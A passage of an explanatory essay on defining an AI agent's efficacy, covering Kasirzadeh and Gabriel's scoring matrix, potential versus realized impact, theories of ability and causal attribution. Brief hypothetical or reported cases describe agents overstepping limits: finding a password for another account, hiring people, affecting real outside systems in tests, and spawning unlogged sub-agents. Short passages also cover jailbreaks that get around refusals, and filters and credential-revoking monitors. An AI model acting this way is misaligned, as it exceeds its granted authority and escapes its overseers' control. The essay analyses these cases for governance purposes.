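# How to define an AI agent's efficacy: potential or realized impact, direct or mediated impact

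## What efficacy means for an AI agent and how it has been scored

Efficacy is an AI agent's power to affect the world around it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, introduce differences in efficacy with two financial systems, one that can only recommend trades and one that executes them by itself, in transactions worth millions of dollars. They draw the same contrast between a medical system that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review and one that gives the treatment through connected medical devices. The two systems in each pair could run on the same software and reach the same conclusion, but they differ in whether a person has to act before anything happens to the portfolio or the patient.

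An adviser with a million clients can move more money, if the clients listen, than a trading program that never places an order. So it is not obvious that the system that executes trades has more efficacy, though most people would probably say it does. Any efficacy score depends on what is counted, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which runs from E.0 to E.5, does not fully settle that.

### AI agents

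An AI agent is an AI system that perceives its environment and acts on it to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. Most recent agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a connection to other software. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that even two leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. The definition in the intergovernmental OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* is close to what definitions have in common: an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, using tools where a goal requires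 them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that one important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents can act, "with direct effects on their environment".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include a chatbot that only talks among their examples of an "AI agent or proto-agent", though it would hardly count as an agent under a definition that requires direct effects. They compared seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and drew four properties from them: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy, goal complexity, and generality (the breadth of tasks an agent can handle). Each property has its own scale from 0 to 5. They posted this work as a preprint on 30 April 2025, and the framework also appeared in *Nature* on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles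 for effective AI governance*. The wording, tables and scores below come from the preprint.

### Control and consequence

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy as an agent's "ability to perceive and causally impact its environment". They treat it as a condition of agency, so something that cannot influence any environment is not an agent. An agent's degree of efficacy depends on its capability within its environment, or the "level of control it can exercise over outcomes", and on how consequential that environment is for human life and well-being. These two components can vary independently, so a program can have great control over an environment that matters to nobody.

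For control they distinguish four levels.

- **Observation only:** the agent can perceive its environment but cannot change it.
- **Minor impact:** the agent has few actions available, or its actions have little effect. The effects are typically local and temporary, and leave the environment close to its baseline state.
- **Intermediate impact:** the agent can bring about substantial and lasting change across several parameters or systems, sometimes a new equilibrium that would not have arisen naturally.
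- **Comprehensive impact:** the agent can reshape its environment across many dimensions and comes near to full control of it.

In the table that combines control with environment, the "minor" level is labeled "constrained", although "minor" describes the size of an effect and "constrained" describes the limits on an agent.

In a footnote to the preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as a possible way to score these levels. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that only observes would score close to 0, a constrained agent below 0.33, an intermediate one from 0.33 up to 0.67, and a comprehensive one 0.67 or above. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not calculate empowerment for any actual system, so for now the levels rest on judgement.

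They sort environments into three types by whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for other actors. A simulated environment, such as a board game on a computer, has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent can affect the outside world, but "only indirectly – via human intermediaries", because a person has to interpret its output, decide on it or carry it out. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human mediation, and its actions may be irreversible.

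Putting the two components together gives the efficacy matrix:

| Level of control | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Except in the row of zeros, each score in the matrix is the sum of 1, 2 or 3 for the level of control and 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. One step up in the importance of the environment therefore raises the score as much as one step up in control. An agent with near-total command of a simulation scores E.3, and so does an agent that can barely affect the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not argue for this equal weighting, and they concede that the weighting of the three environments may need adjustment for particular uses. They present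 the matrix as a heuristic for use in advance, which a closer analysis of each sector should supplement. The scores only rank systems, so the matrix does not imply that an E.4 system has twice the efficacy of an E.2 system.

An efficacy score applies to a particular deployment of a model and only loosely to the model itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that agents built on the same model may have vastly different profiles, depending on their environment and their affordances (the tools, permissions and connections a deployment gives them). The two financial systems, for example, could run the same model with different permissions.

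### The four published scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scale to four systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scores E.1 because it operates in a simulated environment and can affect only the outcome of games. The conversation-only version of ChatGPT-3.5 scores E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide, but cannot act online or change anything physical without a person's help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use scores E.3. It also acts mainly through people, but it can operate a browser and send commands to other programs. A Waymo self-driving car scores E.4 because it moves through real traffic and affects passengers and other vehicles in ways that are hard to undo.

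The chatbot is from 2022 and the Claude model from 2024, and both have long had successors. Their scores are still useful as the framework's own examples of how to apply it, but other definitions of efficacy would rank the systems in a different order.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a score of E.1, which is for a *constrained* agent in a simulated environment, even though they credit it with complete mastery of its domain. Their reason is that AlphaGo cannot alter the rules or structure of the game. Control here means how much of the environment an agent can change, so skill at a task does not by itself give an agent more control.

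The matrix has no column for unmediated action on digital systems, as the score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrates. When a model sends a command to another company's software, the environment is not simulated, because the effect is real. It is not mediated, because no person needs to translate the output into an effect, and it is not physical in the preprint's sense, because the agent handles no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by calling Claude's environment "primarily" mediated and mentioning the more direct route as an addition.

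The trading system from their opening pair falls into the same gap, and the workaround suits it less well because all it does is execute trades without a person. A scorer could classify the market as a mediated environment, the closest category. The adviser and the trader would then share a column, and the scores would reflect the absence of a human decision, which was the point of the comparison, only if the scorer gave the trader a higher level of control. The scorer could instead classify the market as a physical environment because losses are real and hard to reverse. With intermediate control, the trader would then score the same as a self-driving car. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different scores for the same system.

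### Could cause or does cause

A larger uncertainty is whether the preprint's wording defines efficacy as potential or realized impact. Much of the preprint describes efficacy as what an agent could do. The definition uses the word "ability", the values in the matrix represent "increasing levels of potential impact", and another passage describes efficacy as the "scope of what it can do in domains that matter". Empowerment, the suggested measure, is also a capacity. On these passages alone, efficacy is potential impact, meaning the effects an agent could cause in stated circumstances, whether or not it ever causes them. A trading agent with authority over a large account would have high efficacy before placing its first order.

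Other passages fit that reading badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel begin their description of intermediate impact with what an agent "can" create, but then write that an agent reaches the level when "its actions produce noticeable and persistent changes". Taken literally, this means that an agent that has not acted has not reached the level. They also write that the matrix combines its two components "in expectation". In its usual technical sense, an expectation is an average over possible outcomes weighted by probability, which differs from the most an agent could do. A system that could crash a market but almost certainly never will has a large potential impact but may have a small expected impact.

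Near the end of the preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that real-world deployment and the integration of agents into services with hundreds of millions of users cause "dramatic spikes in efficacy". The model itself may be unchanged while the number of people or systems it affects grows. Efficacy could still mean potential impact if the stated circumstances include the user base, since an agent connected to more people could affect more people. But potential impact would then depend heavily on how one describes the circumstances. The remark fits at least as well with a measure of realized impact, which is the difference an agent has made compared with what would have happened without it.

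The matrix cannot settle the matter because it does not include reach. ChatGPT-3.5 scores E.2 whether it has ten users or a hundred million. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list scale of impact, along with speed and reversibility, among several dimensions that might improve the matrix. In the text, then, efficacy rises sharply with the number of users, but the score in the published matrix would not change.

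### By itself or through people

The preprint also leaves open whose actions count. The mediated column counts effects that pass through people, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets its E.2 entirely from that column. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain the row of zeros by saying that observation-only systems cannot exert "direct causal influence". If direct influence were the test, ChatGPT-3.5 would belong in that row too, since by their own account it cannot act without human intervention. The charitable reading, which the published scores support, is that "direct" is a slip and the zeros are for systems with no influence of any kind. The lowest level is then narrower than it seems, because a system that only observes and reports to somebody already acts as an adviser.

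*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed agents, takes its criteria for agency partly from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, but its criterion of environmental interaction requires an agent to change its environment directly through tools, "rather than merely conversing with users". In practice, an agent must have write access to a computer and be able to choose tools, so ChatGPT-3.5 would fail. The index tests separately for impact, and a system passes if it meets any one of three conditions: at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, for open-source projects), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belongs to certain industry bodies or has signed certain safety commitments. These are rough proxies, and two of them concern the developer and are weak evidence about the agent. The index thus makes direct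 ability part of the definition of an agent and treats influence in the world as a separate question with different evidence, whereas the preprint combines the two under one name.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) work on agents in finance and come very close to the opening pair. They give each agent an impact score from 1 to 10 for the maximum potential harm from a wrong or manipulated output. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker with consequential authority gets 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets 10. The score explicitly measures potential impact, and it gives less weight to effects that occur through people. They do not derive this reduction. The owner of the business line assigns the value, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns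 it.

The assessment method can also determine whether potential or realized impact is scored, even if no one has argued for either. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes assessing agents by inspecting their code, and the attributes to be assessed include the agents' environment and the impact of their actions. Code can show which actions an agent is able to take but not how many people will use the agent or follow its advice, so anyone who scores impact from code alone is scoring potential impact.

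### Four definitions

Efficacy can be defined by the impact an agent could cause or by the impact it does cause. The definition can also be limited to direct impact, which follows from the agent's action with no human decision in between, or include mediated impact, which comes about because a person acts on the agent's output. These two choices are independent, so they combine into four definitions.

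Invented figures for the two financial systems illustrate the differences. Suppose the adviser sends one recommendation to each of 100,000 clients, who each have $1,000 to invest, and 20,000 of them make a trade they would not otherwise have made. Its uptake, the share of outputs that lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, is 20 percent. The trading system has authority over an account of $200 million and has so far placed $1 million of orders that nobody would have placed without it. The comparison below shows how much money each system could move at one time and how much it has moved.

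| Definition of efficacy | What counts | Adviser | Trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential, direct only | What the agent could cause with no human decision in between | $0 | $200 million |
| Potential, direct and mediated | The same, plus what people could do on the strength of its outputs | $100 million | $200 million |
| Realized, direct only | The difference the agent has made with no human decision in between | $0 | $1 million |
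| Realized, direct and mediated | The same, plus the difference it has made through people | $20 million | $1 million |

The trader scores higher on three of the definitions, and the adviser scores twenty times higher on the fourth. With a smaller account, say $50 million, the adviser would score higher on two. The adviser scores zero on both direct-only definitions, however many clients it has.

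Expected impact weights each possible effect by its probability in actual use. It is a form of realized impact, although a scorer can estimate it beforehand. If every client had a one-in-five chance of making a new trade because of the advice, the adviser's expected impact would be $20 million before anyone had read a recommendation, and it would rise with each new client. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe efficacy this way when they write about services with hundreds of millions of users, but their matrix works differently, since a scorer can fill in a cell without a probability or a count of users.

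## Potential impact: efficacy as what an agent could cause

Potential impact is a capacity, so an agent can have a lot of it and never cause anything. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever breaks it, and a person is able to raise her arm while it hangs at her side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) classifies both fragility and the ability to raise an arm as powers. Fragility is a disposition, which any object can have, whereas an ability relates an agent to an action.

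Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it. She has only the general ability when she is miles from a court without a racket. A language model that could trade skillfully but has no connection to a market is in much the same position. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents together with their tools and surroundings, so potential impact on their approach depends mainly on specific ability. Assessing what a thief could do with a copy of the model would require looking at its general ability.

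Potential impact covers whatever an agent could cause, so it should include accidents. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability, which requires more control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but no control over the result. A trading program that could crash a share price through a bug has only the simple ability to crash it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to mean intentional ability when they write about control over outcomes, but shareholders would lose the same money whether the program crashed the price intentionally or by accident.

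### A model that always refuses

Suppose a model has the skill to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down, but refuses whenever anyone asks. We could describe its efficacy as high but blocked by its refusals, or as low.

According to the best-known theory of ability, the conditional analysis, someone is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. On this theory, a model that would succeed in attacking a hospital if it tried is able to attack one. A 1968 counterexample by Keith Lehrer suggests otherwise. He imagines having a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it reminds him of blood. He would take a piece if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, and most people would say he is unable to take it. If training can give a model an equally firm aversion to attacking hospitals, that model is unable to attack them in the same sense.

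Work on dispositions offers another way to describe the case. A crystal glass full of styrofoam packing is still disposed to break when struck, although the packing would prevent it from breaking. Philosophers call the packing a mask. They call something a fink if it removes a disposition just when it would take effect. David Lewis's example is a sorcerer who will change the structure of a fragile glass if anyone strikes it, so that it is no longer fragile.

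Safeguards outside a model can act as masks or finks. A filter that deletes harmful commands is a mask, because it leaves the model's skill unchanged. A monitor that revokes an agent's credentials at the first sign of an attack is closer to a fink, because it removes the specific ability at the moment of use. In both cases, the model scored alone has high efficacy that is blocked, while the whole deployment, scored with its safeguards, has low efficacy if they work.

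Refusal that comes from training is harder to classify because the obstacle is inside the model. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) examines a dispute over whether a thing can mask its own dispositions, meaning keep them from showing. Randolph Clarke argues that it can, using the example of a boyhood football game in which he broke free of the defenders and then dropped the ball. He says he was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball got in the way. Sungho Choi replies that this reasoning would absurdly imply that aluminum is disposed to rust but masked by its own oxide layer, and that healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky. Choi concludes that when the obstacle belongs to the thing itself, the thing lacks the disposition. The refusing model would therefore have high but blocked efficacy on Clarke's view and low efficacy on Choi's.

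Kittle's solution is that a full description of a disposition must include its circumstances. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum but not in ordinary air. The required rate of success matters too. A boy might count as disposed to score if he scores in 30 percent of the relevant runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20 percent, so he can have both dispositions at once. Two opposed dispositions exclude each other only if they apply in the same circumstances and both require a high rate.

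This seems right for AI models as well. A model that always refuses in ordinary use is not disposed to attack hospitals under those conditions, but it may be when a user gives it a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its training. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) describe refusal similarly in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. GPT-3.5 usually declined to produce harmful content, but jailbreaks showed that it could, so they treat the refusal as a propensity, a tendency toward one behavior over another, and still count the model as capable of producing such content.

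The answer depends on whether "always" covers every possible prompt or only the prompts that testers tried. If the model has refused only the tested prompts, its potential impact is still high, because someone may find a prompt that works. If it would refuse every possible prompt, nobody can get an attack out of it without changing it, and its potential impact is low however skilled it is. Retraining could remove the refusal, but that would change the model, so a scorer who expects attackers to retrain it should score the retrained version. In practice nobody can test every prompt, so a cautious scorer will usually have to treat a refusing model as powerful and blocked.

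### Two errors about power

Following Anthony Kenny's *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Peter Morriss warns against two errors in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). What Morriss calls the exercise fallacy equates a power with its exercise, and what he calls the vehicle fallacy equates it with the resources that give rise to it. For example, whisky has the power to intoxicate while it is still in the bottle, so the power is not the same as anyone's getting drunk. The alcohol in the whisky gives it this power but is not the power itself.

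An auditor commits the exercise fallacy if she reads a year of an agent's logs, finds that it did little, and concludes that it could do little. The invented trading system had placed only $1 million of new orders but had authority over $200 million, and an auditor could infer almost nothing about the second figure from the first. Definitions can invite the same mistake. In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) propose "impact potential" as one of four attributes for assigning agents to risk tiers, but define it by the consequences "resulting from the agent's actions". An agent that has not acted has no such consequences. Their example of an agent that manages a city's response to disasters fits the name better than the definition, since they stress that it could also coordinate the city's destruction.

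Realized impact is still useful despite the exercise fallacy, because an agent's capacities do not show what difference it has made. The fallacy matters only when someone treats the record of an agent's effects as a measure of its power. Even then, the record is good evidence of ability, though not of inability, because an agent that has done something was able to do it, at least in Mele's simple sense.

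Ranking AI agents by any of their resources, such as model size, training compute, tools or credentials, would be the vehicle fallacy. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) observe that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. They also note that a series of actions, each permitted by the rules, can produce a result that the rules forbid. Checking each permission separately would miss this.

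Dowding (2008) argues in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources in relation to what others have. How much power money gives, for example, depends on how much everyone else has. An agent with a $200 million account could greatly move the price of a small company's shares but hardly affect the price of US government bonds, and its effect would change again if other trading programs reacted to its orders. Dowding is probably right that a complete list of resources, measured relative to those of others, could stand in for power, but that list would have to cover much more than the agent. An auditor could list the agent's tools by inspecting its code, but the code would not show what other traders hold.

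### One model in four circumstances

Under the modal analysis, another theory of ability, an agent is able to do something if it does so in some possible situation that meets a condition C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a template for a family of theories, each of which must specify C. A claim about what an AI agent "could" cause is likewise incomplete until someone specifies the circumstances.

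Zhu and Cai's account of an agentic system is a useful checklist of four parts: the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and credentials. Changing any of the four parts, not only the model, can change what the system could cause.

Suppose the firm in the invented trading example keeps $2 billion on its trading platform. The model's connection to the platform can technically reach all of that money, but its credentials cover only one account of $200 million.

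| Circumstances | What the model has | Money it could move with no human decision in between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | Output that no person reads and no program executes | $0 |
| With its current tools | A connection to the whole platform, with no limit on its use | $2 billion |
| With its current permissions | The same connection, with credentials for one account | $200 million |
| With the best tools anyone could add | Anything that somebody could build or connect | No clear limit |

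The model is equally competent in every row. The second and third rows also have the same tools, so the $1.8 billion difference between them comes entirely from authority. But a permission affects potential impact only to the extent that it limits what the agent is able to do. If the platform rejects orders for other accounts, the model could move $200 million. If the only barrier is an instruction to leave the other accounts alone, the model could still move $2 billion, although the firm has not allowed it to.

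The last row is less useful for comparing models because, with unlimited tools, a tool can do the whole task and hide the differences between them. For example, someone could write a program that empties the firm's accounts when it receives the word "go". Any model that can produce the word could then move all the money, and so could a script that picks words at random. To compare models, a scorer has to give them the same tools and limit those tools, for example to what a skilled team could build in six months.

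Sharkey and colleagues have terms for most of these circumstances. Contextual capabilities are what a system could do with the affordances it has now, and absolute capabilities are what it could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it lacks the contextual capability until someone loads it onto a computer. The row for current permissions gives the trading model's contextual capabilities if something enforces those permissions, and the row for the best tools comes close to its absolute capabilities.

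They also describe reachable capabilities, which have no row in the table. These include whatever a system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. A language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to browse to an online calculator and use it. The trading model, if it had a browser, might find a password for a second account in a shared document. It might even hire people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can search for workers, post a job, check evidence that the work was done and release the payment. They cite a preprint from February 2026 that counted 303 jobs on the site and attributed 99 to software connections. This is one snapshot of one site, but it shows that an agent with no body or legal identity may be able to hire someone who has both. For a deployed agent, reachable capabilities are probably the best basis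 for a score, because a list of current permissions omits them and an unlimited set of tools includes far too much.

Sharkey and colleagues also treat the number of people a system interacts with as one of its affordances. In their terms, the spikes in efficacy that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute to wide deployment are sudden increases in a system's contextual capabilities, while its absolute capabilities stay the same.

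Scorers must also decide how often an agent has to succeed before it counts as able. Romina Jaster's theory, for example, requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations where the agent intends to act. If an agent completes a payroll correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so few firms would say that it can run their payroll. An agent that succeeds in only 10 percent of its attempts to break into a network has about a 65 percent chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts. Requiring the same success rate for every task would therefore overrate some agents and underrate others. A common measure of what AI systems can do is the length of task that they complete half the time. Zhu and Cai point out that many deployments require a higher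 success rate.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for levels of control, measures potential impact in a strict sense. It treats the link between an agent's actions and its later sensory inputs as a communication channel, and measures how much information the agent could send through it. How much the actions reveal about what the agent will sense afterward depends on how the agent chooses them, and empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of choosing. The agent's actual behavior doesn't affect the result, so an agent that never acts has the same empowerment as an identical one that acts all the time. A model that always refuses would also keep its full score, provided that the scorer counts the refused actions as available to it.

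The preprint's thresholds of 0.33 and 0.67 require a score between 0 and 1, but the maximum amount of information that a channel can carry is normally expressed in bits and can be much larger than 1. An agent with two actions that reliably lead to two distinguishable results has an empowerment of 1 bit. If it has 1,024 actions, each reliably leading to a different distinguishable result, its empowerment is 10 bits. Converting bits to the 0-to-1 scale requires dividing by some maximum. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the measure as running from 0 to 1 but do not name a divisor.

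The choice of divisor can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent has two buttons, each with its own result, and another has 1,024 actions that lead to only 32 distinguishable results. Their empowerment is 1 bit and 5 bits, respectively. Dividing by the most information each agent's set of actions could convey, which is 1 bit for the first agent and 10 bits for the second, gives the first a score of 1 (comprehensive control) and the second a score of 0.5 (intermediate control). Dividing instead by the number of bits needed to describe the environment, which is 8 if it has 256 distinguishable states, gives the first a score of 0.125 (constrained control) and the second a score of 0.625. This second method fits the preprint's levels better because they concern how much of the environment an agent can change. But it requires counting the environment's states, which is easy for a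 board game and very hard for a hospital or a market.

Even with a suitable divisor, empowerment covers only effects that the agent can later sense. If an agent sends a payment and never receives any sign of what happened next, the payment adds nothing to its empowerment, though it may have changed the recipient's life.

### The argument from scoring before deployment

The main argument for potential impact is that people need a score before they deploy an agent, because that is when they choose its tools and permissions. The agent has had no effects yet, so the score must be based on what it could do. AI developers' capability thresholds, which call for safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, are based on similar reasoning.

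A score has to come early, but deployment rarely happens all at once. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change an AI system's affordances, and they favor staged releases that start with trusted researchers. The first stage produces effects before the second begins, so evaluators could replace an early score based on capacity with a later one based on recorded effects.

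An agent can have effects before deployment. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a system may have dangerous affordances during training, for instance if it browses the web while it learns. The effects of earlier versions and similar products are also evidence about a new agent.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. An insurer prices a new driver's policy before the driver has had any accidents, using the records of similar drivers. A scorer could likewise estimate an agent's expected impact in advance, taking into account how likely each effect is. The fact that a score is given in advance is a reason to measure capacity only if the probabilities are too uncertain to use, or if some effects are so bad that they should count however unlikely they are. That is plausible for a new kind of agent with access to a power grid, but much less so for a shop's customer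 service agent if hundreds of similar agents have been running for years.

The argument also assumes that people can find out what an agent could do before they deploy it. Tests are good at showing that a system can do something but poor at showing that it cannot, because a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right tools or prompts. Zhu and Cai stress that a test score belongs to the whole system, and that a better interface can raise it while the model stays the same. They cite OSWorld, a set of tasks on ordinary computer software, where the best agent in the original study completed fewer than 12.2 percent of the tasks. OpenAI reported that its Computer-Using Agent later reached 38.1 percent. Both figures are now old, and since the model and the harness both changed, they don't show how much a better harness alone would have helped the first model.

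For this reason, a score for potential impact will often be a lower limit. An upper limit is easier to get from the agent's environment than from the model. If an agent can reach only one account, which holds $200 million and cannot borrow, then it cannot directly move more than that at one time, however capable it is. But it is hard to know what an agent can reach. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in tests had affected real outside systems, so an agent may be able to affect systems its developer did not intend it to.

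## Realized and expected impact: efficacy as what an agent does cause

For any outcome that a scorer can count, such as money invested or patients treated, an agent's realized impact is a difference:

realized impact = outcome with the agent − outcome without the agent

Once a firm has deployed an agent, nobody can observe what the same months would have been like without it, so the scorer has to estimate this baseline. The realized figures for the adviser and the trader, $20 million and $1 million, already depended on a baseline, because they included only trades that nobody would otherwise have made.

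An agent can do a lot of work and make little difference. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions (short units of code) and applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. Yet according to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the page for their data, this raised quarterly output by only an estimated 3.6 percent. One can't subtract the two percentages, because the first measures functions and the second measures code contributions. But a likely reason for much of the gap is that developers would have written many of those functions themselves.

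### Baseline, period and unit

Suppose a shop's customer service agent settles 10,000 refund requests in a month. If nobody would have answered the requests without it, its impact is 10,000 settled requests. If the shop's staff would have settled 9,000, its impact is 1,000. If the shop would have bought a rival agent that settles 9,900, its impact is 100. All three figures are correct. The first compares the agent with no service, the second with the shop's staff, and the third with the next-best product.

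If the baseline is a rival product, each agent in a market with several similar ones would score near zero, even if together they had replaced most of the staff. The old service is usually a more practical baseline because the shop has records of it. But a count of refunds would still miss what the staff did with the time they saved.

The scorer also has to choose the period over which to measure the agent's impact. The agent might clear a one-time backlog in its first month, and customers might discover in its second year that it accepts any claim that a parcel was lost. A longer period includes more of the agent's effects, but the baseline becomes more speculative because the shop's prices, staff and customers would have changed even without the agent.

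The unit of attribution can be one run of an agent, one deployment, or a model across all its users. The scores for small units may not add up to the score for a larger one. For example, 100 copies of a model might manage separate funds and all sell shares in the same company one morning. The price crashes if at least 60 funds sell. If any one copy had been absent, the other 99 would still have sold and the price would still have crashed, so each copy's impact on the crash is zero. Without the model, no fund would have sold and the price would not have crashed, so the model caused the crash even though its copies' scores add up to zero.

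Even the limits of a single run can be unclear. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent could create a sub-agent for part of a task, by calling a copy of itself or training another agent, and that researchers lacked methods for determining when this had happened. If the logs cover only the original agent, they omit whatever its sub-agents did. A score for a whole model, meanwhile, averages over deployments with very different tools. A deployment is probably the best unit for comparison with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, which also depend on an agent's tools and environment, but only a unit larger than a single deployment would have captured the crash.

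### When another agent would have done the same thing

Suppose agents A and B monitor an online shop's server, and either can shut it down. One evening both mistake a rush of customers for an attack. A's command shuts the server down, and B's arrives a second later, when the server is already off. The shop loses $40,000 in sales.

If A hadn't shut the server down, B would have, so a simple comparison with and without A gives A an impact of roughly zero. B also gets zero, since A would have acted without B. The shop lost $40,000 because of an agent's command, but neither agent's score includes the loss.

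Philosophers call this preemption. The simple comparison is the same as the but-for test in law, which counts something as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which are lawsuits over harm. In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

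The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, that handles such cases. They published versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The method represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations that fix the value of each variable given the others. For the server, five variables are enough:

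- **A** and **B** are each 1 if that agent sends a shutdown command, and 0 otherwise.
- **A-works** is 1 if A's command shuts the server down. It equals A.
- **B-works** is 1 if B's command shuts the server down. It is 1 only if B is 1 and A-works is 0.
- **Off** is 1 if either command works.

In the actual case, every variable is 1 except B-works, which is 0. On Halpern's definition, an event caused an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both happened. Second, some change to the event would have prevented the outcome, where any of the other variables may be held at their actual values. Third, the event includes nothing unnecessary, so if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing does not count as the cause.

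To test A, we set A to 0 and hold B-works at its actual value of 0, since B's command did not shut anything down. A-works becomes 0, so neither command works and the server stays on. A's command is therefore a cause of the shutdown. To test B, we set B to 0. A's command still works, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so B's command is not a cause. The original version of the definition also allowed variables to be held at values that never occurred, such as B sending no command, and it needed an extra condition to avoid counting B's command as a cause.

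The same definition gives a sensible result for the 100 funds. No single sale caused the crash, but any 41 sales together did, because without them only 59 funds would have sold, too few for a crash. Each sale belongs to many such groups, so each is what Halpern calls part of a cause.

Whether A alone counts as the cause depends on which variables the scorer includes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) considers a model of the rock-throwing case that contains only the two throws and the bottle. Suzy and Billy have identical roles in that model, and both throws count as causes. Suzy's throw alone counts as the cause only when the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle. To apply this to AI agents, a scorer would need logs that record which command took effect, not just which commands each agent sent.

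Another solution, which Halpern and Pearl mention in *Causes and Explanations*, is to treat a bottle broken by Suzy's rock and a bottle broken by Billy's as different outcomes. The simple comparison then works, because the outcome would have been different without Suzy's throw. But the shop loses the same $40,000 under "shut down by A" and "shut down by B", so this distinction identifies the agent responsible without changing the size of the loss.

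Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful. But the result for A does not depend on the details of his definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares several rival definitions, and all of them count Suzy's throw as a cause, although one also counts Billy's.

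Actual causation establishes whether an agent caused something but not how large its effect was. A scorer could measure the size by removing A and B together, which gives $40,000, and then attribute that loss to A because A's command caused the shutdown. For a manager deciding whether to remove only A, zero is still the right answer, since B would do the same thing. But zero seems wrong as a measure of A's power to affect the world, because a firm could then eliminate an agent's efficacy by installing a backup, even if the agent kept doing everything it did before.

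### Expected impact

Expected impact, like realized impact, depends on how an agent behaves in practice, but it also includes effects that have not happened yet. For one run, it is the sum of each possible effect multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an agent's usual action has an effect of 1, in whatever unit the scorer uses. With a probability of 0.001 per run, it instead takes an action with an effect of 100. Its potential impact is 100, because that is the most it could cause in one run. Its expected impact per run is:

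0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

If the agent completes 500 runs without taking the rare action, its average realized impact is 1. If the runs are independent, the chance of this is 0.999 to the 500th power, or about 61 percent. If the agent takes the rare action once in those 500 runs, the average is 599 divided by 500, or 1.198.

| Impact per run | Rare action never happens in 500 runs | Rare action happens once in 500 runs |
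| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential | 100 | 100 |
| Expected | 1.099 | 1.099 |
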